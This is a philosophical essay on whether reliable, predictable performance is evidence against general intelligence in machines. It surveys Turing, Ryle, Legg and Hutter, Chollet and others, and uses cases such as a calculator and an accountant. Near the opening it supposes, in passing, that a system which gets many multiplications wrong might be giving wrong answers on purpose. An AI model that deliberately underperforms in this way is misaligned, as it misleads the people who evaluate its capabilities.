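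Turing notes that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. Because a system can hide an ability it has but can't display one it lacks, a good record is more informative than a bad one about whether it can multiply. A system that gets 1,000 products right can multiply, but one that gets 500 wrong may also be able to multiply and be giving wrong answers on purpose.

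### Predicting the result and predicting the steps

In Premise 1, the system is both reliable and predictable. If "predictable" means that an observer can expect the next answer to be right, it adds nothing to "reliable". Anyone who knows that the box succeeds 99,999 times in 100,000 already expects it to succeed next time, so this kind of predictability is not a second piece of evidence against general intelligence.

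The same overlap appears in engineers' measures of predictability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides predictability into calibration, the match between confidence and success described earlier, and discrimination, which is how well a score such as a system's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. To measure discrimination, Rabanser and colleagues pair each success with each failure and count how often the system was more confident about the success. A system with a perfect record has no failures to pair, so the measure is undefined.

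Predicting the result is different from predicting the steps, as the case of Deep Blue showed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explains how someone can do the first without the second in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He considers a game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a much weaker player than either, so he can only guess the best move in each position, and he would make the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it implies that Kasparov will win, and the game can prove this wrong.

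His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and the route were completely different. To predict this, he needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

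The friend might also spend the evening cooking or arguing about politics, and the passenger could predict the arrival just as well. Anyone with stable aims and the ability to carry them out is easy to predict in this way, however wide their range of abilities. If the friend wanted to go to the beach instead, the passenger's prediction would change even though the friend's abilities were the same.

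General ability can even make results easier to predict. A narrow system is often predictable only while conditions stay the same. If a road is closed, a driver who has memorised one route may not reach the airport, but one who can read a map, ask for directions or take a train instead probably will. The more alternatives a driver has, the less a passenger needs to know about the obstacles to predict the arrival.

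Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* object that the pattern also occurs without intelligence. One comments that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, another observes that single coin tosses are unpredictable, but the share of heads in many tosses is close to half.

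One reply to the pinball objection is that an observer who knew the probability of every bounce could predict that the ball would reach the bottom without thinking about where it was going. To predict that Kasparov will win, the observer needs to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his moves. Another reader notes that gravity never lets water flow uphill a little so that it can flow down a lot later, whereas a driver will go the wrong way for a while to reach a faster road. A third objects that superfluids do flow uphill in this way. These replies do distinguish Kasparov from pinballs and coins, because his moves depend on a goal.

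Predictable results combined with unpredictable steps do not separate Kasparov from a thermostat, which is the best of the readers' examples. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for as long as the heating works, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. As with the driver, the actions vary with the circumstances and the result stays the same. The reader who proposed this example argues that this pattern shows a control system at work, meaning something that adjusts its actions to bring about a particular result. A thermostat is about as narrow as a control system can be, while Kasparov, as a human being, has general intelligence. So this pattern is not evidence for or against general intelligence.

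Surprising steps are no better as a sign of generality. Material from the Future of Life Institute describes how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made moves that human professionals took for mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early on, but the program's goal was only to win, not to gain more territory. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts even though it played only Go, and anyone who knew its strength would have expected it to win.

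The professionals' error was a natural one, because a surprising move can come from either skill or noise. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines playing against a random player built from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves, much like the RandomBlue example. When this opponent plays a move he thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas a stronger player who does the same has probably seen something he missed. An observer therefore has to know something about the player's record to tell skill from noise.

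How well an observer predicts the steps also depends on how much the observer knows. Yudkowsky mentions that if a chess opponent has 37 legal moves, an observer can trivially make perfectly calibrated predictions by giving each move a probability of 1 in 37. These predictions are almost useless. A grandmaster could predict the same opponent's moves much better, but that would not make the opponent any less intelligent.

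*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result, one of the limits that AI safety researchers have to work within. This result does not carry over to multiplication, where each problem has only one right answer and even the most capable system will give it. Being able to predict a system's answers in multiplication therefore does not show that it falls short of the intelligence in question, so the result does not support premise 2 for that task.

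Intelligent agents also have reasons to make themselves predictable. *Predictability is Underrated* accepts General Stonewall Jackson's advice to mystify, mislead and surprise the enemy in a conflict, but argues that elsewhere it is better to be predictable, because other people can then plan around you. If a writer publishes on a regular schedule, readers can set aside time for the work and may decide to pay for a subscription. A person can also be predictable in one setting and not in another. A woman might bluff unpredictably at poker in the evening and arrive at work at nine every morning. Her colleagues would find her much more predictable than her opponents would, but neither group could infer much from this about how many things she can do.

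### Surprise and determinism

In 1843, Ada Lovelace made an early version of the complaint that computers only do what people tell them. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned but never completed, she wrote that the machine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that "it can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." One variant of this objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise.

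Turing answered in 1950 that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he didn't calculate carefully enough what to expect. For example, he would assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and be surprised when the experiment came out differently. He expected critics to credit such surprises to a creative act in his own mind rather than to the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

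Turing blamed the objection that machines can never surprise us on the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption. If it were true, anyone who wrote a program would know everything it would do. But someone can know all the rules of multiplication and still not know what 748,391 times 562,847 is.

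This answers the claim that machines never surprise us, but it does not show that surprising machines are intelligent. A pocket calculator can surprise a careless user, and Turing admits that his own surprise came more from his haste than from the machine's abilities.

Turing's radio talk the following year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, bears more directly on premise 2. He agreed with Lovelace about how people used computers at the time. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, and "the less doubt there is about what is going to happen", the happier the mathematician was. But Turing thought this reflected how people chose to use computers, not what computers could do. A payroll program is predictable because its owners wanted it to be, which doesn't show what the same computer could do with another program.

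Turing also denied that people necessarily understand the consequences of the orders they give a machine. A gardener can grow a plant from seed without knowing how germination works. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

People sometimes confuse this argument with one about determinism. A system is deterministic if its present state and inputs fix what it does next. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. Anyone with a short table of its states can predict the lamp forever. He says digital computers are easier to predict in principle than the physical world, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.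 Small errors in an observer's knowledge of a computer's state do not grow in this way.

A deterministic system can still be very hard to predict in practice. The Manchester computer that Turing worked with had about 2¹⁶⁵'⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so nobody could write out a table of them. An observer who has the program can predict the machine's behaviour only by doing the calculation, which may take as long as running the machine, and prediction is even harder without the program.

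Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, covering roughly one in 600,000 of the possible questions. The program was deterministic, and as long as the machine worked properly, it reliably gave the right reply by its own rules. Its task was also extremely narrow, yet it was unpredictable to anyone who saw only its replies.

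An observer usually can't tell from behaviour whether a system is deterministic. Turing points out that a machine choosing by the digits of π looks the same from outside as one that throws dice. This matters because some people suspect that a truly intelligent system must be free of fixed laws. Deutsch, who wants an AGI to be able to refuse any task, accepts that it could be deterministic.

Determinism does not guarantee reliability either. Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which it states something false. A deterministic machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence will sometimes reach false ones even when it works exactly as designed. A machine that "never makes mistakes" in Turing's sense is free only of errors of functioning, and its answers may still often be wrong.

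Turing does connect intelligence with unpredictability. In his 1950 paper, he writes that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation, though only slightly. But he also says that a learning machine's teacher may be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it and still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A machine could therefore depart slightly from disciplined behaviour and still produce results its teacher can count on, even if the steps behind them are obscure.

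The other remark, from his 1948 report, is about observers. He says that if we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence", so one person may consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. This plausibly describes what happens when people learn how a chess program works. But as a description, it doesn't support premise 2, because people can lose the temptation to call something intelligent without discovering that it isn't.

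The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was making a stronger claim, that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, much as being red depends on how things look to normal people in normal light. If so, predictability might count against intelligence after all, since it changes how observers respond. But she takes Turing's normal observer to be an average interrogator with no expertise about machines, and his normal conditions to be a conversation in which the questions can be about almost anything. An engineer who can predict a system's every output is not such an observer, and a calculator that answers every multiplication correctly would fail if asked to write a sonnet.

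## What would make a reliable performance intelligent?

If reliability and predictability leave open whether a system is intelligent, something else has to settle it. Philosophers and computer scientists have made several proposals, which partly answer different questions. Some are about what makes a single performance intelligent, such as one multiplication, while others are about what makes the performer intelligent, whatever it is doing at the time. The answers can differ because an intelligent person can recite a times table without thinking.

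### Meeting a standard and applying it

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem. One answers by rote while thinking about cricket, and the other thinks about what he is doing. Ryle points out that we would not say the inattentive boy was working out the problem.

Ryle takes the same view of machines and trained animals. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. We save the word for the people responsible for what they do. Ryle writes that "to be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". People apply criteria when they try to get things right by watching for mistakes and correcting them, building on what worked, and learning from others' examples.

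Ryle's examples of the clock and the seal don't support premise 2, even though both perform flawlessly. He counts success in an intelligent performer's favour, saying that people who know how to fish or argue tend to do it well. His point about the clock is only that performing well is not enough to make a performer intelligent.

Ryle contrasts skill with habit. In a habit, each performance is a replica of the earlier ones, whereas in an intelligent practice, each performance is modified by them. Adults walk along pavements by habit, without minding their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind tests what works, stays ready for emergencies and teaches himself as he goes.

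The two also come from different kinds of teaching, as Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Drill produces automatic routines that people can perform perfectly without intelligence, while training develops the pupil's judgement. An army recruit drilled to shoulder his rifle might eventually do it in his sleep, but nobody expects him to read a map in his sleep. Once trained in map-reading and shooting, he can judge his own performance, which the seal cannot do.

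Ryle argues that someone who acts intelligently is doing one thing in a particular manner. The attentive boy's performance isn't made intelligent by an extra act in his head, such as reciting the rules of multiplication before he follows them, because a person can also choose and apply rules cleverly or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of consulting the rules, that earlier act would need one too, and nobody could ever begin.

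Ryle judges whether a performance is skilful by what else the performer can do. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's-eye. If he was skilful rather than lucky, he can get close to it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. If his next shot goes wide, the following ones will probably get closer. He can also advise the soldier beside him on how much to allow for the wind. No single piece of this evidence is decisive, but Ryle thinks a modest collection usually is.

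The boys can take a similar test. Ryle says that a child has not properly learned the multiplication tables until he can apply them, for example by saying how many toes there are in a room with six people. A person can have a perfect record and still fail a test like this. In the 1945 lecture, Ryle imagines having memorised a list of road distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley. He can recite the list on demand, but when told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford.

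Each of these tests covers one skill, which limits what it can show about general intelligence. A chess program that learned from its mistakes and adjusted to each new opponent would have much of what Ryle looks for in a skilled player, but it might still be unable to do anything else. The boy who is thinking about cricket does not multiply intelligently, but he may well be cleverer than his classmate. So even if Ryle is right that a drilled performance involves no intelligence, we can't conclude that the performer has none.

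Another problem with Ryle's account of habit is that it conflates two meanings of "automatically", as Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting automatically*. Acting automatically can explain a mistake, as when someone drops a briefcase in the rubbish bin and carries the rubbish bag to work, but it can also explain success. Hertzberg imagines a colleague, Joe, who never forgets to turn off the lights and set the burglar alarm when he leaves the office. Joe explains that he does it automatically. He is reliable because he doesn't have to think about it.

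According to Ryle, a person acting from pure habit does not exercise care. Hertzberg replies that this is a criticism, and that it would be nonsense to apply it to someone whose performance was spotless. He thinks we should say instead that she does not *need* to exercise care, which is praise. He adds that practically every skilled performance includes some elements that require no attention, so it is not helpful to divide what people do into attentive and automatic actions.

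Hertzberg's objection is especially awkward for Ryle's claim that intelligent performances change while habits repeat. Someone who has completely mastered long multiplication has nothing left to correct. If conditions stay the same, her thousandth calculation should look much like her nine-hundredth, and it would be odd to say that her skill became a mere habit when she perfected it.

Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, defend a reading of Ryle that avoids this. They point out that he did not object to effortless skill. In later essays he wrote that abilities people acquire painfully can become completely unhesitating. He also wrote that a tennis player absorbed in a match is still thinking, because he is applying what he has learned to fresh situations. Bäckström and Gustafsson contrast Ryle with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that people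 stop using judgement once an ability becomes effortless. On their reading of Ryle, a practised skill can be automatic, in that it needs no deliberation, and still be intelligent.

Bäckström and Gustafsson also deny that a skill requires past practice. Ryle gives the example of a clown who trips on purpose, after much rehearsal. They imagine a clown gifted enough to do it perfectly on his first try. His tripping is still a skill, because it makes sense to ask him when he learned it and who taught him, even if he answers that nobody had to. They think these questions make no sense for purely automatic behaviour, where we can ask only things like when it became a habit.

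Hertzberg accepts that this separates skills from behaviour that is literally automatic. But he thinks effortless habits belong with the skills, because we can ask how someone learned them. That seems right. If the company moves the alarm panel, Joe will notice and adjust, much as the marksman adjusts to the wind. Ryle can concede this by giving up only the idea that a person must be paying attention at the time to act intelligently. He was already close to this view in 1945, when he remarked in passing that "skills contain habits".

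The distinction between drill and learning is harder to apply to a machine. Bäckström and Gustafsson admit that their account is circular, because learning in Ryle's strict sense already involves judgement, one of the things they want to explain. They don't see this as a fault, since they are describing how these concepts fit together. But because of this circularity, two people who disagree about whether a machine has judgement can't settle it by asking whether the machine learned its task or was merely drilled. The marksman test is more useful to the two people, since they can change the conditions and watch what happens without first agreeing on what the machine is.

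### Adding up success across environments

Ryle asks how someone does one thing. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), ask how well an agent would do at everything. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

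- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with something the agent can observe and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total reward limited to 1 in each.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
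- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

We would score an agent by multiplying its expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adding up the results. Simpler environments get more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor.

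A toy version has only three environments: a game with a switch, a multiplication task and a maze. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) Each allows one attempt, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the success rate, or reliability.

| Agent | Switch (weight 1/2) | Multiplication (weight 1/4) | Maze (weight 1/8) | Score |
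|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Generalist with the specialist as a part | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Generalist that has practised multiplication | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.7475 |

The specialist is like the pocket calculator in case A. Its score is low because of the two zeros, and all of that score comes from its perfect multiplication. Any agent in the table would score higher if it became more reliable at multiplication and no worse at anything else. This measure therefore doesn't support Premise 2.

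If an observer knows only that an agent multiplies perfectly, the agent's score could be anywhere from 0.25, if it fails at everything else, to 0.875, if it does everything else perfectly.

The last two rows, cases B and C, have almost equal scores. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes Legg and Hutter's definition as agnostic about implementation, so an agent's score depends on its results and not on how it produces them. The measure is therefore useless for distinguishing B from C, but it shows that the distinction need not matter to how capable the whole system is.

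A high score does not always indicate breadth. A specialist that played the switch game perfectly and failed at everything else would score 0.5. A generalist that succeeded half the time in each of the three environments would score only 0.4375, even though it can do more kinds of things.

We can only approximate an agent's score on the full measure, because nobody can compute complexity in general. No program can always find the shortest program that produces a given environment, since some of the shorter candidates may run for a very long time and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their definition would need more work before anyone could turn it into a practical test.

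The weights also depend on the reference machine. Multiplication takes a shorter program on a machine that has it built in. Suppose that on a different machine the complexities of the switch game, multiplication and the maze are 4, 1 and 5 bits, which makes the weights 1/16, 1/2 and 1/32. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.475, so the specialist ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

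Switching reference machines can change each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But an extra ten bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024, so even a fixed limit can allow large changes in the ranking. If a ranking put a calculator above an accountant, most people would choose another reference machine. They would then be relying on a view about which tasks matter that did not come from the formula.

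### Learning quickly and coping with shortages

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He therefore thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, however many tasks it covers. To judge how efficiently a system learns, we have to consider what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before.

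Chollet's reason is that developers can produce skill without intelligence, by building the necessary knowledge into a system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. Suppose two students each get 1,000 multiplications right. One copied the answers from a table, and the other worked out the method from twenty examples. By his account, only the second student learned intelligently, but nobody could tell this from their answers, which are identical.

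Skill alone therefore neither establishes nor rules out intelligence. A calculator acquires no skills, because engineers built in the only one it has, and that would still be true if it were wrong half the time. The person with pencil and paper did learn to multiply, but we would need to know how much teaching it took before giving her credit.

In his formal account, Chollet also separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it generates to carry out a task. A polished routine can therefore be a product of intelligence without being an exercise of it. Ryle would disagree about the tennis player, whose quick, practised strokes he regards as examples of thinking. But both writers consider success in a familiar situation poor evidence of intelligence, and think an unfamiliar one is a better test. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for this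 purpose. It is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out each rule from a few examples.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare Chollet's distinction with the one psychologists make between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason flexibly about new problems). They include both in their own definition, and there is a good case for this. Someone who has spent sixty years slowly mastering medicine, carpentry and several languages may learn less efficiently than a quick teenager who has hardly learned anything yet, but she can reach many more kinds of goal.

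The AI researcher Pei Wang also focuses on adaptation, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Of all these definitions, his comes closest to making reliability evidence against intelligence. A system that never fails because it always has all the knowledge and resources it needs may not be intelligent in Wang's sense.

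Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some successful creatures are like this. Nematode worms and shellfish that stay in one place have simple needs and stable surroundings, so they can thrive with simple strategies. Crosby and Shevlin call this the "Resilient Idiot" approach. But they think Wang's definition also leaves out two kinds of system that do seem intelligent.

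Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never lacks what it needs. Their example is bee navigation. Bees use landmarks and the position of the sun, and on overcast days they can use the polarization of light. They also keep track of their speed and direction. If one method fails, another is usually available, so a bee rarely if ever lacks what it needs to navigate. Crosby and Shevlin consider this a sign of sophistication. On their view, the abilities that make bees seem intelligent also make them reliable navigators.

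Crosby and Shevlin quote Wang's answer to this example, which is that the shortage has to affect the system's situation as a whole but need not affect every task. A bee could have all it needs for navigation and still lack what it needs for other tasks, just as a person can know everything she needs for multiplication and very little about her new job. Wang's definition therefore can't be used to defend premise 2, because a system can perform one task reliably while facing shortages everywhere else.

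Crosby and Shevlin respond that we can imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain who would still be intelligent. A village doctor might come close if, after forty years, she never meets a case she can't treat. It would be strange to say that she became less intelligent as her knowledge grew. Wang could reply that she no longer needs to adapt but still has the ability, and would use it if a new disease arrived. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from a system's record of reliable performance whether it satisfies his definition.

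The other kind of system is the "Fragile Genius". Crosby and Shevlin's example is a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably find food, clothing or even the materials for composing. The composer copes badly with shortages, yet seems intelligent. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because we would struggle to get food or build a shelter without the culture and technology around us.

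Crosby and Shevlin conclude that the definition of intelligence should give somewhat more weight to success at complex tasks, while keeping adaptation as its main theme. If we accept this, a good record at a difficult task counts slightly in favour of intelligence. But the composer is a better example of intelligence than of *general* intelligence, because we are impressed by an achievement in a single field.

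### Is anyone's intelligence general?

The trouble with the reference machine is an example of a wider problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise. We could score a system's general intelligence by listing every type of task, weighting each by how much it matters, and combining the system's results, but someone else could make an equally sensible list with different weights and get a very different score. They conclude that general intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that there is no sharp break between narrow and general systems.

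They also point out how much people's success depends on their surroundings. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. We can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and nobody treats these limits as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

For the same reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a single strange mistake shows very little. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics treat such mistakes as proof that these programs don't understand what they classify, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without casting doubt on human intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that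 people can't see.

They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with combinations of strengths and weaknesses that we don't see in people. This affects what we can infer from good performances too. When a person multiplies well, we can guess that she can also count change and read a bus timetable, because human abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations. A machine that multiplies perfectly might be able to do neither, or both and many other things.

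Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss single tasks and small ranges of tasks, so they leave room for evidence to build up over many different ones. We can also make some comparisons without choosing particular weights. An accountant with a calculator can multiply almost as well as the calculator alone and can do many other things, so she comes out ahead unless nearly all the weight is on arithmetic. The choice of weights matters much more when each system is better than the other at something, as with the composer and the bee.

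Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. They think it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as the best example of it. Evolution equipped us for survival, so walking is easy for us and chess is hard, while for computers the reverse is true. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with programs that are not particularly difficult to write.

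This claim could undermine the main objection to premise 2. The accountant and the person with the paper are counterexamples only if they have general intelligence. If all humans are specialists, a defender of premise 2 could say that these two are reliable specialists, like the calculator.

But that would save premise 2 by making it useless. If no human being has general intelligence, then the accountant lacks it whatever her work is like, and so does a colleague who gets every sum wrong, so reliability would no longer help us distinguish who has it from who doesn't.

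The claim is also doubtful under the working definition, which requires many kinds of goals and situations, but not all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of incredible things. In Morris and colleagues' terms, Carlsen's weakness against computers is one of performance, not generality. He could lose every game to a computer and still cook, give an interview and learn a new language.

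Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have also objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk say that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides could be right, because Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits. We can't tell from either claim whether a general system can be reliable at multiplication.

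Goldfeder and colleagues offer a reason to expect specialists to be better at their tasks. A system with limited energy can do more with it on a few tasks than on infinitely many, because each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. They use these points to argue that nobody could build a system that scored well across all the environments in Legg and Hutter's definition.

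This gives some support to the modest claim that reliability is evidence of narrowness, at least when we compare systems with equal resources. It doesn't support premise 2, because a system can do many kinds of task without doing infinitely many, and one with more resources might be both broader and more reliable than a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the goal for AI. Such a system could learn to outdo people at any important task they do, and could also do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it mainly by how quickly it learns new tasks, but the goal also includes excellent performance.

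### The verdicts side by side

None of these writers discusses cases A, B or C, so the table gives the verdicts their accounts imply. The calculator does poorly on every account, but never because it is reliable. If it became erratic, its score on Legg and Hutter's account would fall even lower, and the other verdicts would stay the same. Unlike Deutsch's account, none of these requires the freedom to refuse a task.

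| Account | What matters | A: calculator | B: accountant with a calculator | C: person with pencil and paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Applying standards and correcting oneself | Not intelligent | The accountant acts intelligently if she uses judgement in choosing and checking; the calculator does not | Intelligent if she works out the answer, but not if she gives it by rote |
| Legg and Hutter | Success added up over all environments | Low score | High score | High score, almost the same as B |
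| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | None, since it learns nothing | Depends on how she learns, which the answers don't show | Depends on how she learns, which the answers don't show |
| Wang | Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | Not intelligent | Intelligent, if she can adapt when she runs short | Intelligent, if she can adapt when she runs short |
| Crosby and Shevlin | Adapting, with some credit for success at complex tasks | Little or no credit | Intelligent, with some credit for complex work | Intelligent, with some credit for complex work |
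| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | The range of goals and environments | Very narrow | General to a considerable degree | General to a considerable degree |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | How quickly and widely a system can learn | Not adaptable | An adaptable specialist | An adaptable specialist |

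## Can a general system have narrow parts?

The accountant with a calculator is intelligent or general on most of the accounts in the last table, while the calculator itself is neither on any of them. So a general system can have a narrow part. But the accountant would be just as general without the calculator, which only makes her better at arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether a general system could consist only of narrow parts.

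### From part to whole, and from whole to part

Concluding that a system is narrow because one of its parts is narrow is an example of what logicians call the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole is like one of its parts. Suppose an inspector opens the sealed box that multiplies six-digit numbers, sees a calculator and reports that the box can do only arithmetic. He has overlooked the person pressing the keys. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that even if a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company may have.

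The fallacy of division is the reverse mistake of assuming that what is true of the whole is true of its parts. If the inspector knows that the box can also plan journeys, he might conclude that the calculator can plan them too. Few people would conclude that, but many would expect at least one part to be able to plan a journey by itself.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, show why this expectation can also be wrong. They describe a battery, a copper wire and a socket that, connected in the right way, light any bulb someone screws in. The battery produces current, the wire carries it and the socket passes it on, but no single part or pair of parts can light a bulb. General intelligence could likewise belong to a system that has no general parts.

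Sometimes a narrow part makes the whole system narrow. If the accountant could communicate only through a calculator's keys and display, her clients would get little from her except numbers, whatever else she could do. So someone who finds a narrow part in a system also needs to know how it connects to the rest.

### A narrow organisation of general people

A payroll office is narrow in one sense, because it only turns timesheets into payslips, but its clerks can also cook, argue about politics and learn languages. A client who receives correct payslips on the same day every month might wrongly suppose that a simple program produces them.

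In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that specialised AI systems have advantages over general ones, and they classify organisations the same way as software. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks. They count a big firm as specialised if it offers outsiders only a few services, even if it does accounting, sales and recruitment internally.

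The paper acknowledges that this definition is not fully rigorous, partly because it is unclear how to count tasks. When a language model translates messages on a social media site, its task could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next piece of text", and how general the model seems depends on which description is used.

Their definition also measures what a system offers, which may be much less than what it can do. The payroll clerks offer only one service, but if a flood closed their office, they could move the work to somebody's kitchen and organise a party afterwards. As a group, they are still general under the working definition of general intelligence, which concerns ability.

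A 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, gives a clearer case of people with general intelligence forming a narrow system. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Any of the students could have held a conversation or planned a journey, but they could not use those abilities in the translation, because each saw only a few digits and had a fixed rule to apply.

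### What does the selecting and combining?

One argument that narrow parts are enough comes from the theory of computation. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing held that anything computable can be built up from elementary operations, each of which a fixed mechanism can carry out. If general intelligence is computable, some arrangement of very simple parts could produce it. But an adding circuit doesn't control when it is used, so we also need to ask how such a system would choose among its parts and combine their results.

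In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can explain a mind by the work of inner workers, as long as each is less capable than the whole it helps to explain. If we say that people recognise faces because an observer inside the head looks at an image and recognises it, we have to explain how that observer does it, and so on without end. Ryle found a similar regress in the idea that every intelligent act needs an earlier one. Dennett thought we could instead divide a mind into a team of fairly clever workers, divide each of them into a team of stupider ones, and continue until the jobs were so simple that a machine could do them.

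For example, a team could multiply 47 by 6 even if no member could do it alone. One worker knows only the products of single digits and reports that 7 × 6 is 42. Another writes down the 2 and carries the 4. The first worker reports that 4 × 6 is 24, and a third, who can only add small numbers, adds the 4 to get 28. The answer is 282. The workers have to act in the right order, but for this task a written list of steps is enough to ensure that.

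A general system would need a manager more flexible than a list, and one might suspect that this manager holds all the intelligence. Dennett would divide the manager up as well. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he described a mind in which many specialists compete for influence and none is in overall charge. On his view, a fairly general manager may appear when we describe the system broadly, but not in full detail.

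This is a strategy for explaining intelligence, and it doesn't tell us how to divide up any particular ability, such as noticing that a problem is worth solving. The human brain gives some reason to think such a division exists. No single nerve cell can plan a journey, so narrow parts must be able to plan one together, unless something other than the brain's cells and their connections does the planning.

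The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the mind has both general and narrow parts. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and language depend on modules, which work quickly and automatically on one kind of input and can use very little of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual module can't use the measurement.

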